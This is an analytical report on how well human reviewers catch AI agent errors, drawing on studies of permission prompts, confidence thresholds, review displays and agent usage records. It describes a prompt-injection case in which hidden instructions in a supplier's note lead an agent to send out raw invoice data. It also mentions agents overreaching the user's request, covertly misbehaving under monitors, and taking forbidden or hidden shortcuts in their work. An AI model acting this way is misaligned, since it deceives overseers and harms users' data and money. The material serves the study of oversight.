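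Models also differ widely in other tests. In *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (2026), GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 92.4% on all questions to 96.8% on the 30% it answered with the most confidence, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy stayed flat as less confident answers were excluded. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy was 85.3% overall but 11.3% on the 10% of questions it answered with the most confidence, so a rule that accepted only those answers would have accepted mostly errors.

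Asking a model to check its own answer can help, though not reliably. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), self-checking cut a small model's error rate at 80% coverage from 36.9% to 27.1% on a set of science questions. On questions designed to elicit common falsehoods, self-checking cut the rate only from 44.4% to 39.5%, while a simpler measure based on the model's word probabilities cut it to 37.5%.

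Confidence may be a worse guide for long tasks. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had coding agents attempt 100 software tasks and asked the same models to judge the results. When reviewing finished work, GPT-5.2-Codex predicted a 73% success rate, but the true rate was 35%. Correcting for this overconfidence would still leave a company with a poor ranking, because a successful attempt got a higher score than a failed one only 58% of the time. Telling the reviewing model to look for bugs raised that figure from 55% to 64% for Claude Opus 4.5 but left it unchanged for GPT-5.2-Codex. With only 100 tasks, these differences could be due to chance. The models are also several generations old, so a company should draw the curve for its own agent rather than rely on either result.

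A threshold can't catch errors that the system makes confidently. In one of the clinical audits, a patient with liver disease had fluid in the abdomen that nobody had tested, so the record couldn't show whether it was infected. The right answer was that data were missing. Thirteen of the 16 systems gave a definite answer instead, with confidence between 78% and 100%.

### The answer key

The reliability figures also depend on the answers that Chatrath and colleagues treated as correct. Three AI models worked through each audit with the full marking criteria, and their majority verdict became the reference answer. Clinicians decided only the 11 audits on which all three disagreed. Two of the three models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were also among the systems tested.

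In a sample of 75 audits, clinicians agreed with the reference answer on 64 of the 70 that had a majority verdict. They agreed on all 46 where the models had been unanimous and on 18 of the 24 where they had split two to one. The clinicians worked from the models' reports instead of searching the records themselves, so they could have missed evidence that all three models overlooked.

A model can also reach the right answer by taking a forbidden shortcut, such as ruling out an infection without a test result. When Chatrath and colleagues counted any audit with such a shortcut as a failure, the review needed at the 76% target rose from 29.6% to 41.6% for Sonnet 5 and from 39.2% to 46.9% for GPT-5.4. The benchmark includes many difficult audits by design, so a hospital with more routine cases might need less review.

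Both papers come from Scale AI, which sells human evaluation work and so has a commercial interest in showing that human review needs careful measurement. Readers can use the published tables to change the main assumption about reviewers and recalculate the results.

### The same audits with weaker reviewers

The assumed 90% success rate looks high for the audits that reach a clinician. When two clinicians independently judged the same 25 audits, they agreed on 80%. Escalated audits are probably harder than average. On those where the three models disagreed, a clinician graded against the reference answers would have scored 75%.

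If reviewers get 75% of escalated audits right and the thresholds stay the same, Sonnet 5's reliability falls from 85.6% to 81.1%. Its lower bound is 78.2%, so it still passes the 76% target. GPT-5.4's reliability falls from 82.8% to 76.9%, and it fails because its lower bound is 73.8%. GPT-5.4 depends more on its reviewers because it escalates more of the work. Its policy passes only if reviewers get at least 80.5% of escalated audits right, compared with 67.7% for Sonnet 5.

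Weaker reviewers also make the later reviews poor value. If reviewers are right 75% of the time, it takes 2.5 reviews to gain one more correct audit among the 45 in which Sonnet 5 is least confident. Among the next 66 it takes about 15 reviews, or 440 dollars at 30 dollars each, because the system is already right on 68% of them and reviewers can add little. These groups are small, so the exact figures are uncertain.

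A company that reset its thresholds for weaker reviewers would have to send them more audits. If reviewers were right 80% of the time, meeting the 76% target would require review of 41.6% of audits for Sonnet 5, 68.8% for GPT-5.4, and all audits for nine of the 16 systems. Under the expected-loss rule, by contrast, a company with poor reviewers should ask them to check less. A fixed reliability target must be met regardless of cost, so the company needs more reviews when each one achieves less. It should then consider whether the target is worth the cost before hiring more reviewers.

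The success rate *a*_h is also easy to confuse with the detection rate, but it includes answers that were right before review. Sonnet 5 was already right on 61 of its 111 escalated audits, so a reviewer who approved everything would score 55%. If reviewers never change a right answer to a wrong one, they reach 90% by correcting 78% of the wrong answers. To pass at 76%, they need to correct about 28% of Sonnet 5's errors, but 56% of GPT-5.4's. If they caught only 13.6%, like the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment, neither policy would pass.

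## Experiments on what reviewers catch

The 13.6% detection rate comes from an experiment Anthropic published in August 2026. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment, where they had to answer permission prompts. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about approvals.

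They blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands. Anthropic's automated check, called auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands. The published figures give the full breakdown:

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

People would have added very little as a second check. The testers blocked six (about 5%) of the 116 dangerous commands that the automated check allowed, so using both would have raised the detection rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. At 2 dollars a check, each additional dangerous command caught would have cost about 350 dollars. The real cost would be much higher because people would also have to check the safe commands.

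The testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as they went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check stayed equally good. Fatigue may not explain all of this decline. Testers who click quickly probably get through more prompts, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the dangerous command at random.

Fatigue also can't explain most of the misses, because testers missed 83% of the dangerous commands even early in the session. The exhausted reviewer in Turan's model does better, catching 20%. If the testers had kept up their early performance, they would have caught about 17% overall instead of 13.6%.

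With so many testers, chance could plausibly move the 13.6% by only about two percentage points. The larger uncertainty is whether the figure applies outside the experiment. The testers had little to lose from a deleted file because the code wasn't theirs, and people protecting their own projects might look harder. But the testers may also have been more careful than usual because they knew someone was evaluating them.

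The test also used only one kind of error, an obviously dangerous command, which is what the automated check is designed to block. Both the testers and the check might do worse on subtle mistakes. Anthropic doesn't report how often either blocked safe commands in the experiment, which matters because a check that blocked everything would catch 100% of the dangerous ones. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, since it published the results to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The gap is so large that these limits probably don't reverse the comparison for commands of this kind, but they are good reasons not to use 13.6% as the detection rate for a clerk who checks invoices.

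### Finished work that looks right

A reviewer can recognise many dangerous commands from the text alone. Errors in finished work are often harder to see, because a wrong result may look just like a correct one.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants ran several tasks at once, including one to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts at that task ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of those three got the right answer.

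In the second study, participants judged finished results using three kinds of summary. They recognised 39% of wrong results with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text that cited its evidence, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The checklist also took the longest, at about nine minutes per wrong result compared with seven for the flowchart. Each kind of summary was used for different tasks, so the comparison is rough. When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable. A flowchart can show that the agent visited the right website without showing that it misread the page.

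The third study tested a new display built around the checklist, with links from each requirement to the relevant part of the agent's log. Twelve new participants each judged eight results, half of them wrong, using the new display for four and the ordinary log for the other four. They were right 77.1% of the time with the new display and 72.9% with the log, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

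That small gain came from participants rejecting fewer correct results, not from catching more errors. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong results with each display. They rejected two correct results with the log and none with the new display.

When participants did catch an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the log. When they missed one, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the log. Both differences are uncertain with so few people, and the difference in time could be zero. But if the rise in confidence is real, a company that asks for a second opinion whenever the first reviewer is unsure would get one on fewer of the missed errors.

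In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how people check an agent's work. They asked 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed the supplied checks, and in two it had a silent defect, an error that those checks didn't detect. The instructions said that the checks covered only basic functionality. Of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, participants fixed 28, or 39%.

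In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again might not reveal the error. A participant could find it by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero. Dissanayake and colleagues used recordings of participants' actions to work out where each review succeeded or failed.

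| What happened | Silent defects |
|---|---|
| The participant ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Further checks were too general to find the defect | 23 |
| The participant tested for a different problem | 5 |
| A test revealed the defect, but the participant didn't recognise it | 5 |
| The participant recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| The participant fixed the defect | 28 |

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than the study required. The most common kind of failed review was a general check, such as running the same example again or asking the agent to check its own code. A company that judged reviewers by whether they had run extra tests would count most of the failed reviews as careful. It couldn't rely on the reviewers' confidence either, because participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases in which they left the defect in place.

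Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, though making the repair probably accounts for part of the difference. Programming skill also seemed to matter. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, but there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

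The success rate varied more between tasks, from 8% on one task to 75% on the refund task, than between beginners and advanced programmers. This is a problem for any calculation that uses a single detection rate. A clerk might catch most duplicate invoices but almost no misread currencies, so the company would need a separate estimate for each kind of error.

### Why reviewers miss errors

Reviewers may miss an error because they are tired, because errors are rare, because they trust the agent too much, or because they can't see the evidence. A company needs to know which of these is the main problem before it spends money on a solution.

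Research on fatigue goes back to Norman Mackworth's *The Breakdown of Vigilance During Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). People watched a pointer move around a dial for two hours and had to report its occasional double jumps. They missed more after the first half hour. Shorter shifts and fewer requests reduce this kind of decline, but they would not have helped Anthropic's testers much, since most missed the command even when it came early.

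Even a reviewer who isn't tired can miss things because they are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for targets in cluttered images. Participants missed about 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and about 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a session, so rarity may account for many of their misses. Dangerous commands are probably even rarer in ordinary use.

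The company could instead filter out harmless requests. Unlike a rest, this would increase the share of requests reviewers see that need their attention. Jarmak describes a 2025 experiment by Kale and colleagues on agents that misbehaved covertly. Sending people only the cases an automated monitor had flagged raised the detection rate by about 15% compared with having them oversee everything, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Adding known errors to the queue to test reviewers would also make errors less rare.

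People may also check less when they expect the agent to be right. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua, 2022) found that recruiters who worked with a better AI put in less effort and judged applicants less accurately than recruiters who worked with a worse one. A more accurate agent can therefore reduce the share of errors that reviewers catch, which cancels some of the benefit of its accuracy.

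The programming study shows signs of the same thing. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but 1 of 11 when they completed one correct task in between. The second group had only six people, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that a single success may be enough to restore trust. Participants also improved after Dissanayake and colleagues showed them how their first three solutions had done, from 10 of 36 silent defects fixed to 18 of 35. Practice could explain some of that improvement.

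Telling reviewers about their own misses may therefore reduce over-trust. Making them commit to a judgement before they see the AI's answer may also help. Jarmak cites an experiment with 199 people in which measures of this kind reduced over-reliance where explanations of the AI's answer had not. Making checks easier may help too, since people in five other experiments Jarmak cites relied less on wrong answers when checking them took less effort.

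None of this helps if the reviewer can't see what is wrong. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a setup script. The command looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run. Even a rested and suspicious reviewer could only guess, or reject every script. Uninformative prompts like this contributed to 31 of the 290 reports the paper analysed.

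Evidence of an error may be in the log even when nobody shows it to the reviewer. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents, using an AI model to read and label each log. In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Software that showed reviewers this evidence could make review more useful without making them read the whole log.

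A company can also use planted errors to find out why its reviewers miss things. If reviewers catch fewer errors late in a shift, fatigue is a likely cause. If they catch errors when half of the items are faulty but not when one in a hundred is, the problem is rarity. If they catch more when they don't know the work came from a trusted agent, they trust the agent too much. If they still miss an error when they know there is one and have plenty of time, they probably need better evidence or more expertise.

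### Reviews that caught more

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which better evidence greatly improved reviewers' decisions. In the experiment, 80 volunteers approved or denied an agent's requests, half of which were malicious. In one example, a user tells the agent to send an auditor only the totals from a set of invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note make the agent copy the raw invoice data into a file, which it later asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file has an ordinary name, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made it.

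Each volunteer used one of four displays and made 12 decisions.

| What the display showed | Malicious requests denied | Legitimate requests denied | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's instructions and a full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequences | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33 seconds |

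Most of the improvement came from simply giving people the evidence. Organising it raised the detection rate by a further 8.3 percentage points, but after statistical adjustment the effect could be anything from a gain of about 20 points to a loss of about 4. When a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 malicious requests with each of the last two displays. The experiment also assumed that the organised display was always correct, but in a separate test the software that produces it detected 107 of 120 violations.

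Volunteers with more evidence also stopped more legitimate requests, which matters when most requests are legitimate. Suppose the same rates applied to our payment agent, where 2% of payments are wrong and each error loses $500. Sorting out a wrongly stopped payment costs $20, and reviewers earn $80 an hour. After subtracting these costs, a check would be worth about $2.50 with the short description and $4.07 with the organised evidence. If only 1% of payments were wrong, either kind of check would be worth about 25 cents, because the extra time and false alarms would cancel out the benefit of catching more errors.

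People without a technical background can also catch many problems if they understand what the agent proposes to do. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. The agent proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a pass to an airport lounge. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and allowed 94.1% of the actions the user's tasks required. They spent about eight seconds on each decision.

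The task was much easier than judging a computer command. Each prompt described the action in plain language and included details such as the amount of money, and the whole session took about 11 minutes. The detection rate may be too low, because some participants may have been happy for the agent to do more than the user had asked. For example, 30 of 34 allowed it to call the airport to confirm a flight. Excluding that action, participants blocked 68% of the rest.

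A second group saw only ten of the 18 actions, because an AI model had approved the other eight. The ten included all seven that went too far. This group approved 46% of those seven, compared with 40% in the group that saw all 18, so there was no sign that fewer prompts made people more careful. But 18 prompts are probably too few to tire anyone, so this is weak evidence about the effect of filtering over a full day's work.

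A third group wrote rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. Each rule told the agent to go ahead, to ask first, or never to take that kind of action. The group chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 67% of the excessive actions that the agent asked about. Overall, they blocked only 40% of excessive actions. Writing the rules may have reassured them, but Yan did not test this. Some of the group also joined later, without random assignment. The result suggests that a rule may protect a company less than it expects if the rule only sends the decision back to a person.

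These detection rates are all well above 13.6%, but errors were also much more common in these experiments.

| Experiment | Share of cases that were faulty | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One prompt per session | 13.6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 67%, including visible failures | 39% of silent defects fixed |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third study | 50% | 54% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 39% | 60% |
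| Hossain and colleagues | 50% | 45% to 76%, depending on the display |

The tasks and the people differed too much for the table to show how much of the gap is due to rarity. Hossain and colleagues recommend experiments that vary the share of malicious requests. Until someone runs them, a company should expect the better displays to do worse in daily use than in the laboratory.

A good result may also be partly due to the agent rather than the reviewer. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), 22 people did online tasks on websites with manipulative designs, such as a pre-ticked box agreeing to share personal data. They did half of the tasks alone. For the other half, they watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator agent and could let the recording continue or reject what the agent was doing. The share of people who avoided the manipulation was higher with the agent in ten of the 16 tasks,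 equal in four and lower in two. For the pre-ticked box, for example, it was 33% alone and 80% with the agent.

Yet participants reported noticing fewer manipulative designs when they watched the agent than when they worked alone. Many looked only at the part of the page the agent was using. They often stopped the agent because it did something unexpected, and so avoided the manipulation without recognising it. When the researchers tested Operator by itself, it avoided the manipulation in 11 of the tasks and paused to ask the user in the other five. In those five, where the outcome depended most on the person, the average success rate was 54%, but only 25% when a website misleadingly suggested that the user had to register.

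A reviewer may contribute more if they know something the agent doesn't. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes experiments in which a scientist worked with several AI agents. The agents often diagnosed problems from code and logs, while the scientist often caught errors that required scientific judgement, particularly by looking at images that one of the agents had made from the results. The lead agent often caught errors that the person or agent responsible had missed, but the scientist often caught about as many. These counts leave out errors that nobody noticed, so they don't give a detection rate. But the scientist knew what a physically plausible result should look like, and so could check the work without following the agents' reasoning. Many participants in the programming study had no such independent check, and some simply asked the agent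 whether its code was right.

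## Usage records and surveys of working agents

Usage records show how often people approve, refuse or switch off an agent's requests, but rarely whether they were right to do so, because in ordinary use nobody plants a dangerous command to test whether the reviewer will catch it.

### What an approval rate can show

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to the figures that Anthropic published in August 2026. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click through by reflex. They may well do so, but the rate alone doesn't prove it, because it also depends on how many requests deserved a refusal. Let *q* be the share of requests that someone should refuse, *d* the detection rate, and *f* the share of sound requests that users refuse anyway. Then

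share of requests refused = *qd* + (1 − *q*)*f*.

Very different reviewers can all end up refusing 3% of requests.

| Reviewer | Requests that deserve refusal | Detection rate | Sound requests refused | Bad requests approved per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches everything | 3% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Misses most bad requests | 10% | 30% | 0% | 70 |
| Refuses at random | 1% | 3% | 3% | about 10 |

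The experiment in which paid testers missed most of the dangerous commands is better evidence of rubber-stamping, because the right answer was known. Users reject 39% of plans, so any habit of approving by reflex seems limited to the small, frequent requests.

### Prompts that never appear

The 97% covers only the prompts that users see. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips all permission prompts, and 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the text commands that let an agent run almost any program. If every session had the same number of actions, users would be refusing only about 2% of all actions.

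Users can also write rules that allow certain commands. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one for shell commands, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Some rules are narrow, but one that allows any Python program allows nearly anything, because a Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere. Anthropic says that 5% allow every shell command and another 43% have rules like the Python one. It isn't clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those who wrote a rule, so the share of users with a very broad rule could be about 48% or about 24%.

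Switching prompts off can be reasonable. If a prompt takes five seconds and the user's time is worth 80 dollars an hour, each prompt costs 11 cents. For a user who catches no larger a share of dangerous commands than the testers did, and for whom a dangerous command would cost 500 dollars, prompts save money only if more than about one command in 600 is dangerous. But this calculation leaves out losses to other people, and users don't need to switch off every prompt, because a few narrow rules that let harmless commands run without one would save much of the same time.

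Companies can lose control of this choice when tired engineers bypass the prompts entirely. Gusto, an Anthropic customer, adopted the automated check because its engineers were starting to do this. The check has since blocked something in about 10% of Gusto's sessions, but that figure doesn't measure how many of the blocked actions would have done harm.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic has also compared outcomes in real use, using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. All the sessions came from accounts that had agreed to share their data. An AI model scored each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A severity score of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live business database.

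Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm scored 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. The rate was also lower with the automated check at every other level of severity Anthropic tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions of each kind its system flagged. If there were 10,000 sessions of each kind, and the system flagged 100 of the manual ones and 300 of the automated ones, serious harm would appear in about six manual sessions and seven automated ones, and the apparent advantage would be gone. This could happen if the safety system tends to flag a session after the automated check has blocked an action, because the flagged automated sessions would then include many without harm.

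Users also chose their own mode. Manual approval was still the default, so the manual group probably included more beginners. It may also have included people who kept the prompts on because they were working near something valuable. Both differences would make manual approval look worse than it is. But people who chose the automated check may have left the agent running longer, giving it more chances to do damage.

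The scores add more uncertainty. The grading model had to decide from the record whether the user had asked for an action, which is harder when the user approved it without requesting it. Anthropic doesn't report how often people agreed with the model's scores.

The comparison agrees with the experiment with testers, so it somewhat supports the view that the automated check is at least as safe as ordinary clicking. But the comparison is too weak to show that the check reduces serious harm by more than half. Anthropic could test that by randomly assigning the mode for new sessions and counting harm in all of them, flagged or not.

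### From approving to interrupting

People supervise agents differently as they gain experience. In its February 2026 study of autonomy, Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

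Anthropic interprets this as people switching from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong. If so, a task with 20 turns and 60 permission prompts would require 60 approvals from a beginner but only about two interruptions from an experienced user. The experienced user saves proportionally less time, because watching also takes time, which the records don't measure. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds and is easy to watch. By January 2026, however, the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes, and few people are likely to have watched those from start to finish.

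Users also interrupt for reasons other than catching an error. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in others the user had enough help to continue alone. If the mix is the same for experienced users, they correct the agent or give it missing context in about 3% of turns.

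The trend may also be due more to differences between users than to the effects of experience. The analysis covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time of publication had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have trusted the agent more from the beginning. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which would lead to more interruptions, and that the default settings make beginners more likely to approve each action.

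Fewer interventions can also mean that the agent needs less help. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. But people also seem to be less involved where the work is most complex. On Anthropic's public API, a person had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Both percentages are upper limits, because the model that classified the actions sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when they had none.

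### Help on request

An agent can also stop on its own to ask the user something. Claude Code asks for clarification more often than users interrupt it, and it asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It stops most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Only 11% of stops are to get approval or confirmation, and 12% are to ask for a password or other access.

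Driverless taxi companies such as Waymo also employ remote staff whom a car can contact for advice when it can't interpret a scene. Until they reply, the car keeps driving itself or waits where it is safe to stop. The number of staff needed depends on how often cars need advice rather than how far they drive.

If each car in a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 asked for help once every two hours and each answer took a minute, answering would keep about eight people busy at any moment. With 12 people on duty, the average wait would be about three seconds by the Erlang C formula. If staff instead had to approve a manoeuvre every 30 seconds in each car, and each approval took five seconds, about 167 people would be busy at any moment, 20 times as many, even though each decision is much quicker.

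Help on request costs less than checking every case because people check only the cases the agent is unsure about, but it misses mistakes the agent makes with confidence. In the payment agent example, the agent gets 20 of 1,000 invoices wrong, each check costs 2 dollars, and reviewers catch 70% of the errors they see. If the agent asks about 50 invoices and these include 12 of the errors, reviewers catch about eight errors for 100 dollars, or 12 dollars each. Checking the other 950 invoices would cost 1,900 dollars and catch five or six more errors, at about 340 dollars each. That is worth doing if a wrong payment costs 500 dollars, but not if it costs 200.

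The calculation assumes that answering an agent's question takes no longer than approving an action. It may take much longer. A clerk can approve a payment with a click, but may have to check how much cash the company has before telling the agent which of two suppliers to pay first.

### How far companies let agents run

Most companies with working agents seem to have supervised them closely. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues surveyed people who build agents, analysed 86 systems in production or pilot use, and interviewed the teams behind 20 systems. In the survey, 68% of the systems took at most ten steps before a person intervened.

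A company might choose such a limit because the chance of a mistake grows with each step. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, with independent errors, completes ten steps without a mistake 90% of the time, but 100 steps only 37% of the time. Stopping every ten steps lets a person correct a mistake before the agent builds on it, but 100 steps then require ten checks, which cost 20 dollars at the usual price. Pan and colleagues say that teams deliberately keep runs short, giving up some of what the agent could do in exchange for reliability.

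They also found that teams relied mainly on human evaluation to judge whether an agent works well in 74% of the systems. People's time therefore limits how quickly a team can test a change to the agent, as well as how much work the agent can finish. The 74% is a share of systems, not the share of the agents' output that a person checks.

Delay was a smaller problem for most of these systems. About two thirds could take minutes or longer to respond, and 15 of the 20 systems covered in the interviews could run in the background, some of them overnight. A company can let that kind of work wait for a reviewer with little disruption. Voice agents have to answer at the speed of conversation, which leaves no time for a person to check each reply.

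The survey is less reliable as a measure of how common these practices are. Even if all 86 teams answered the question about steps, chance alone could move the 68% by about ten percentage points in either direction. The researchers also recruited many respondents through their own networks and events. The answers date from 2025, when agents were much weaker, so companies may allow longer runs now. Pan and colleagues warn against treating the percentages as fixed.

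### Agents that wait for people

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, interactive agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour worked by employees. It concludes that human attention now limits what the agents can produce. Agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in sessions waiting for a person, according to *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), a news report on the study.

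Without any of that waiting, a session would finish in a fifth of the time, but someone would have to be free whenever an agent had a question. The delay may be serious when an agent is fixing a broken website and trivial when it is writing a report due on Friday. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026), a commentary on the study, points out that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. A high share of waiting time is therefore weak evidence that a company needs more reviewers.

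The shortage is easier to see in reading time. The study estimated how long employees would need, at 250 words a minute, to read everything their agents wrote in a week. Hochstein lists some of the results.

| Department | Hours to read a week's output | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
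| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

At 80 dollars an hour, reading all the agents' output would cost about 34,000 dollars a week for each employee in engineering and research. An employee who read for ten hours a week would get through a little over 2% of their share. Most of it probably isn't worth reading, because agents write a great deal on the way to a result, but the employee still needs a way to choose which 2% to read.

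One engineer complained that agents ask for trivial help as urgently as they report an emergency, so a person has to look at each request to find out whether it matters.

Employees have responded by building tools to help. Some use one agent to sort other agents' requests or review their work. Wilmers and colleagues call this "meta-work". Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that it rose from 10% to 22% of employees' interactive sessions, and Hochstein notes that the infrastructure group had the highest share, at 29%. Time spent on meta-work should count as time spent on oversight, even though it doesn't look like review. If an engineer spends 20 hours on a tool that saves each of ten colleagues half an hour of reading a week, it takes four weeks to save as much time as it took to build, and longer if agents change and the tool needs repairs.

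Anthropic is unusual in having early access to its own models and a staff who know them well. Other companies may run far fewer agents per employee and have more time to read what the agents write.

### Review queues for agent-written code

Software teams record review times in detail because developers usually submit changes as pull requests, which others can discuss before someone merges them into the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) uses one company's records to divide the time a pull request takes into three parts: writing the code, waiting for the first human review, and reaching a decision after that review.

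Pull requests written with AI took longer, mainly between first review and decision. After adjustment for the author, the month and the size of the change, this stage was about 15% longer over the whole study and about 20% longer in its later period. The extra wait for a first review was small by comparison. This suggests that reviewers in this company needed more time to decide on AI-written code once they had started, rather than putting off the review. The stage also includes time when the reviewer is doing something else or the author is making corrections, so it doesn't measure reviewers' work.

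AI may have slowed the whole queue even though the difference in waiting time is small. A large volume of AI-written code would delay every pull request behind it, including those that people wrote by hand. Because the analysis compares pull requests from the same month, a delay that affected both kinds equally would not appear in the result.

Open-source projects seem to merge agents' code much faster than people's. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the median time to merge was shorter for agents' pull requests in every month it examined. A smaller share of agents' pull requests than of people's received any review, but the gap was narrowing. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests made by people working with AI were closed without explicit review, possibly because many dealt with easy tasks.

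The speed comes largely from changes that nobody discussed. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) reports that 57.7% of the agents' merged pull requests were merged within six minutes of their creation. Those that received a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours, though some of those comments came from other software. The overall median would be under six minutes, which would represent hardly any of the changes that somebody had looked at.

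A shortage of reviewers can lead to longer waits where a company requires review, or to unreviewed code where a project doesn't. A team that tracked only the time to merge would see merging without review as an improvement. It should also track the share of changes that a person reviewed, and how many of the unreviewed changes it later had to repair.

### Work that the logs miss

Some oversight leaves hardly any trace in usage records. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, observed a computational biology laboratory that was testing how well AI agents do ordinary research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group.

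The agent's answer fell within the permitted range, so it would have passed a check of the result. When the team examined the agent's method, they found that it had used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed. On another set of flies, the same shortcut could have given a badly wrong answer. A log of approvals would have recorded a finished task and an accepted result, but not the work it took to discover the problem.

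Reading agents' messages can take longer than doing the task. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five cooperating agents answered a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words, which would take about 29 minutes to read at the speed used in Anthropic's study, so most people would check only the answer.

An expert can sometimes find a much quicker check. In another task, an agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging forward. The lead researcher plotted the positions of the left and right front legs. A walking fly moves them alternately, so if the two lines didn't rise and fall in turn, something had gone wrong before the labelling began. The check takes a few seconds, but only someone who knows how flies walk would think of it, and the review time doesn't include the hours spent learning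 that.

Even this check can miss mistakes. The laboratory commonly uses both Python, which counts from zero, and MATLAB, which counts from one. An agent that moved data between them without allowing for the difference could attach every label to the wrong video frame. The program would run without errors and the plot would still look right, so the researcher would have to suspect the mistake and look for it.

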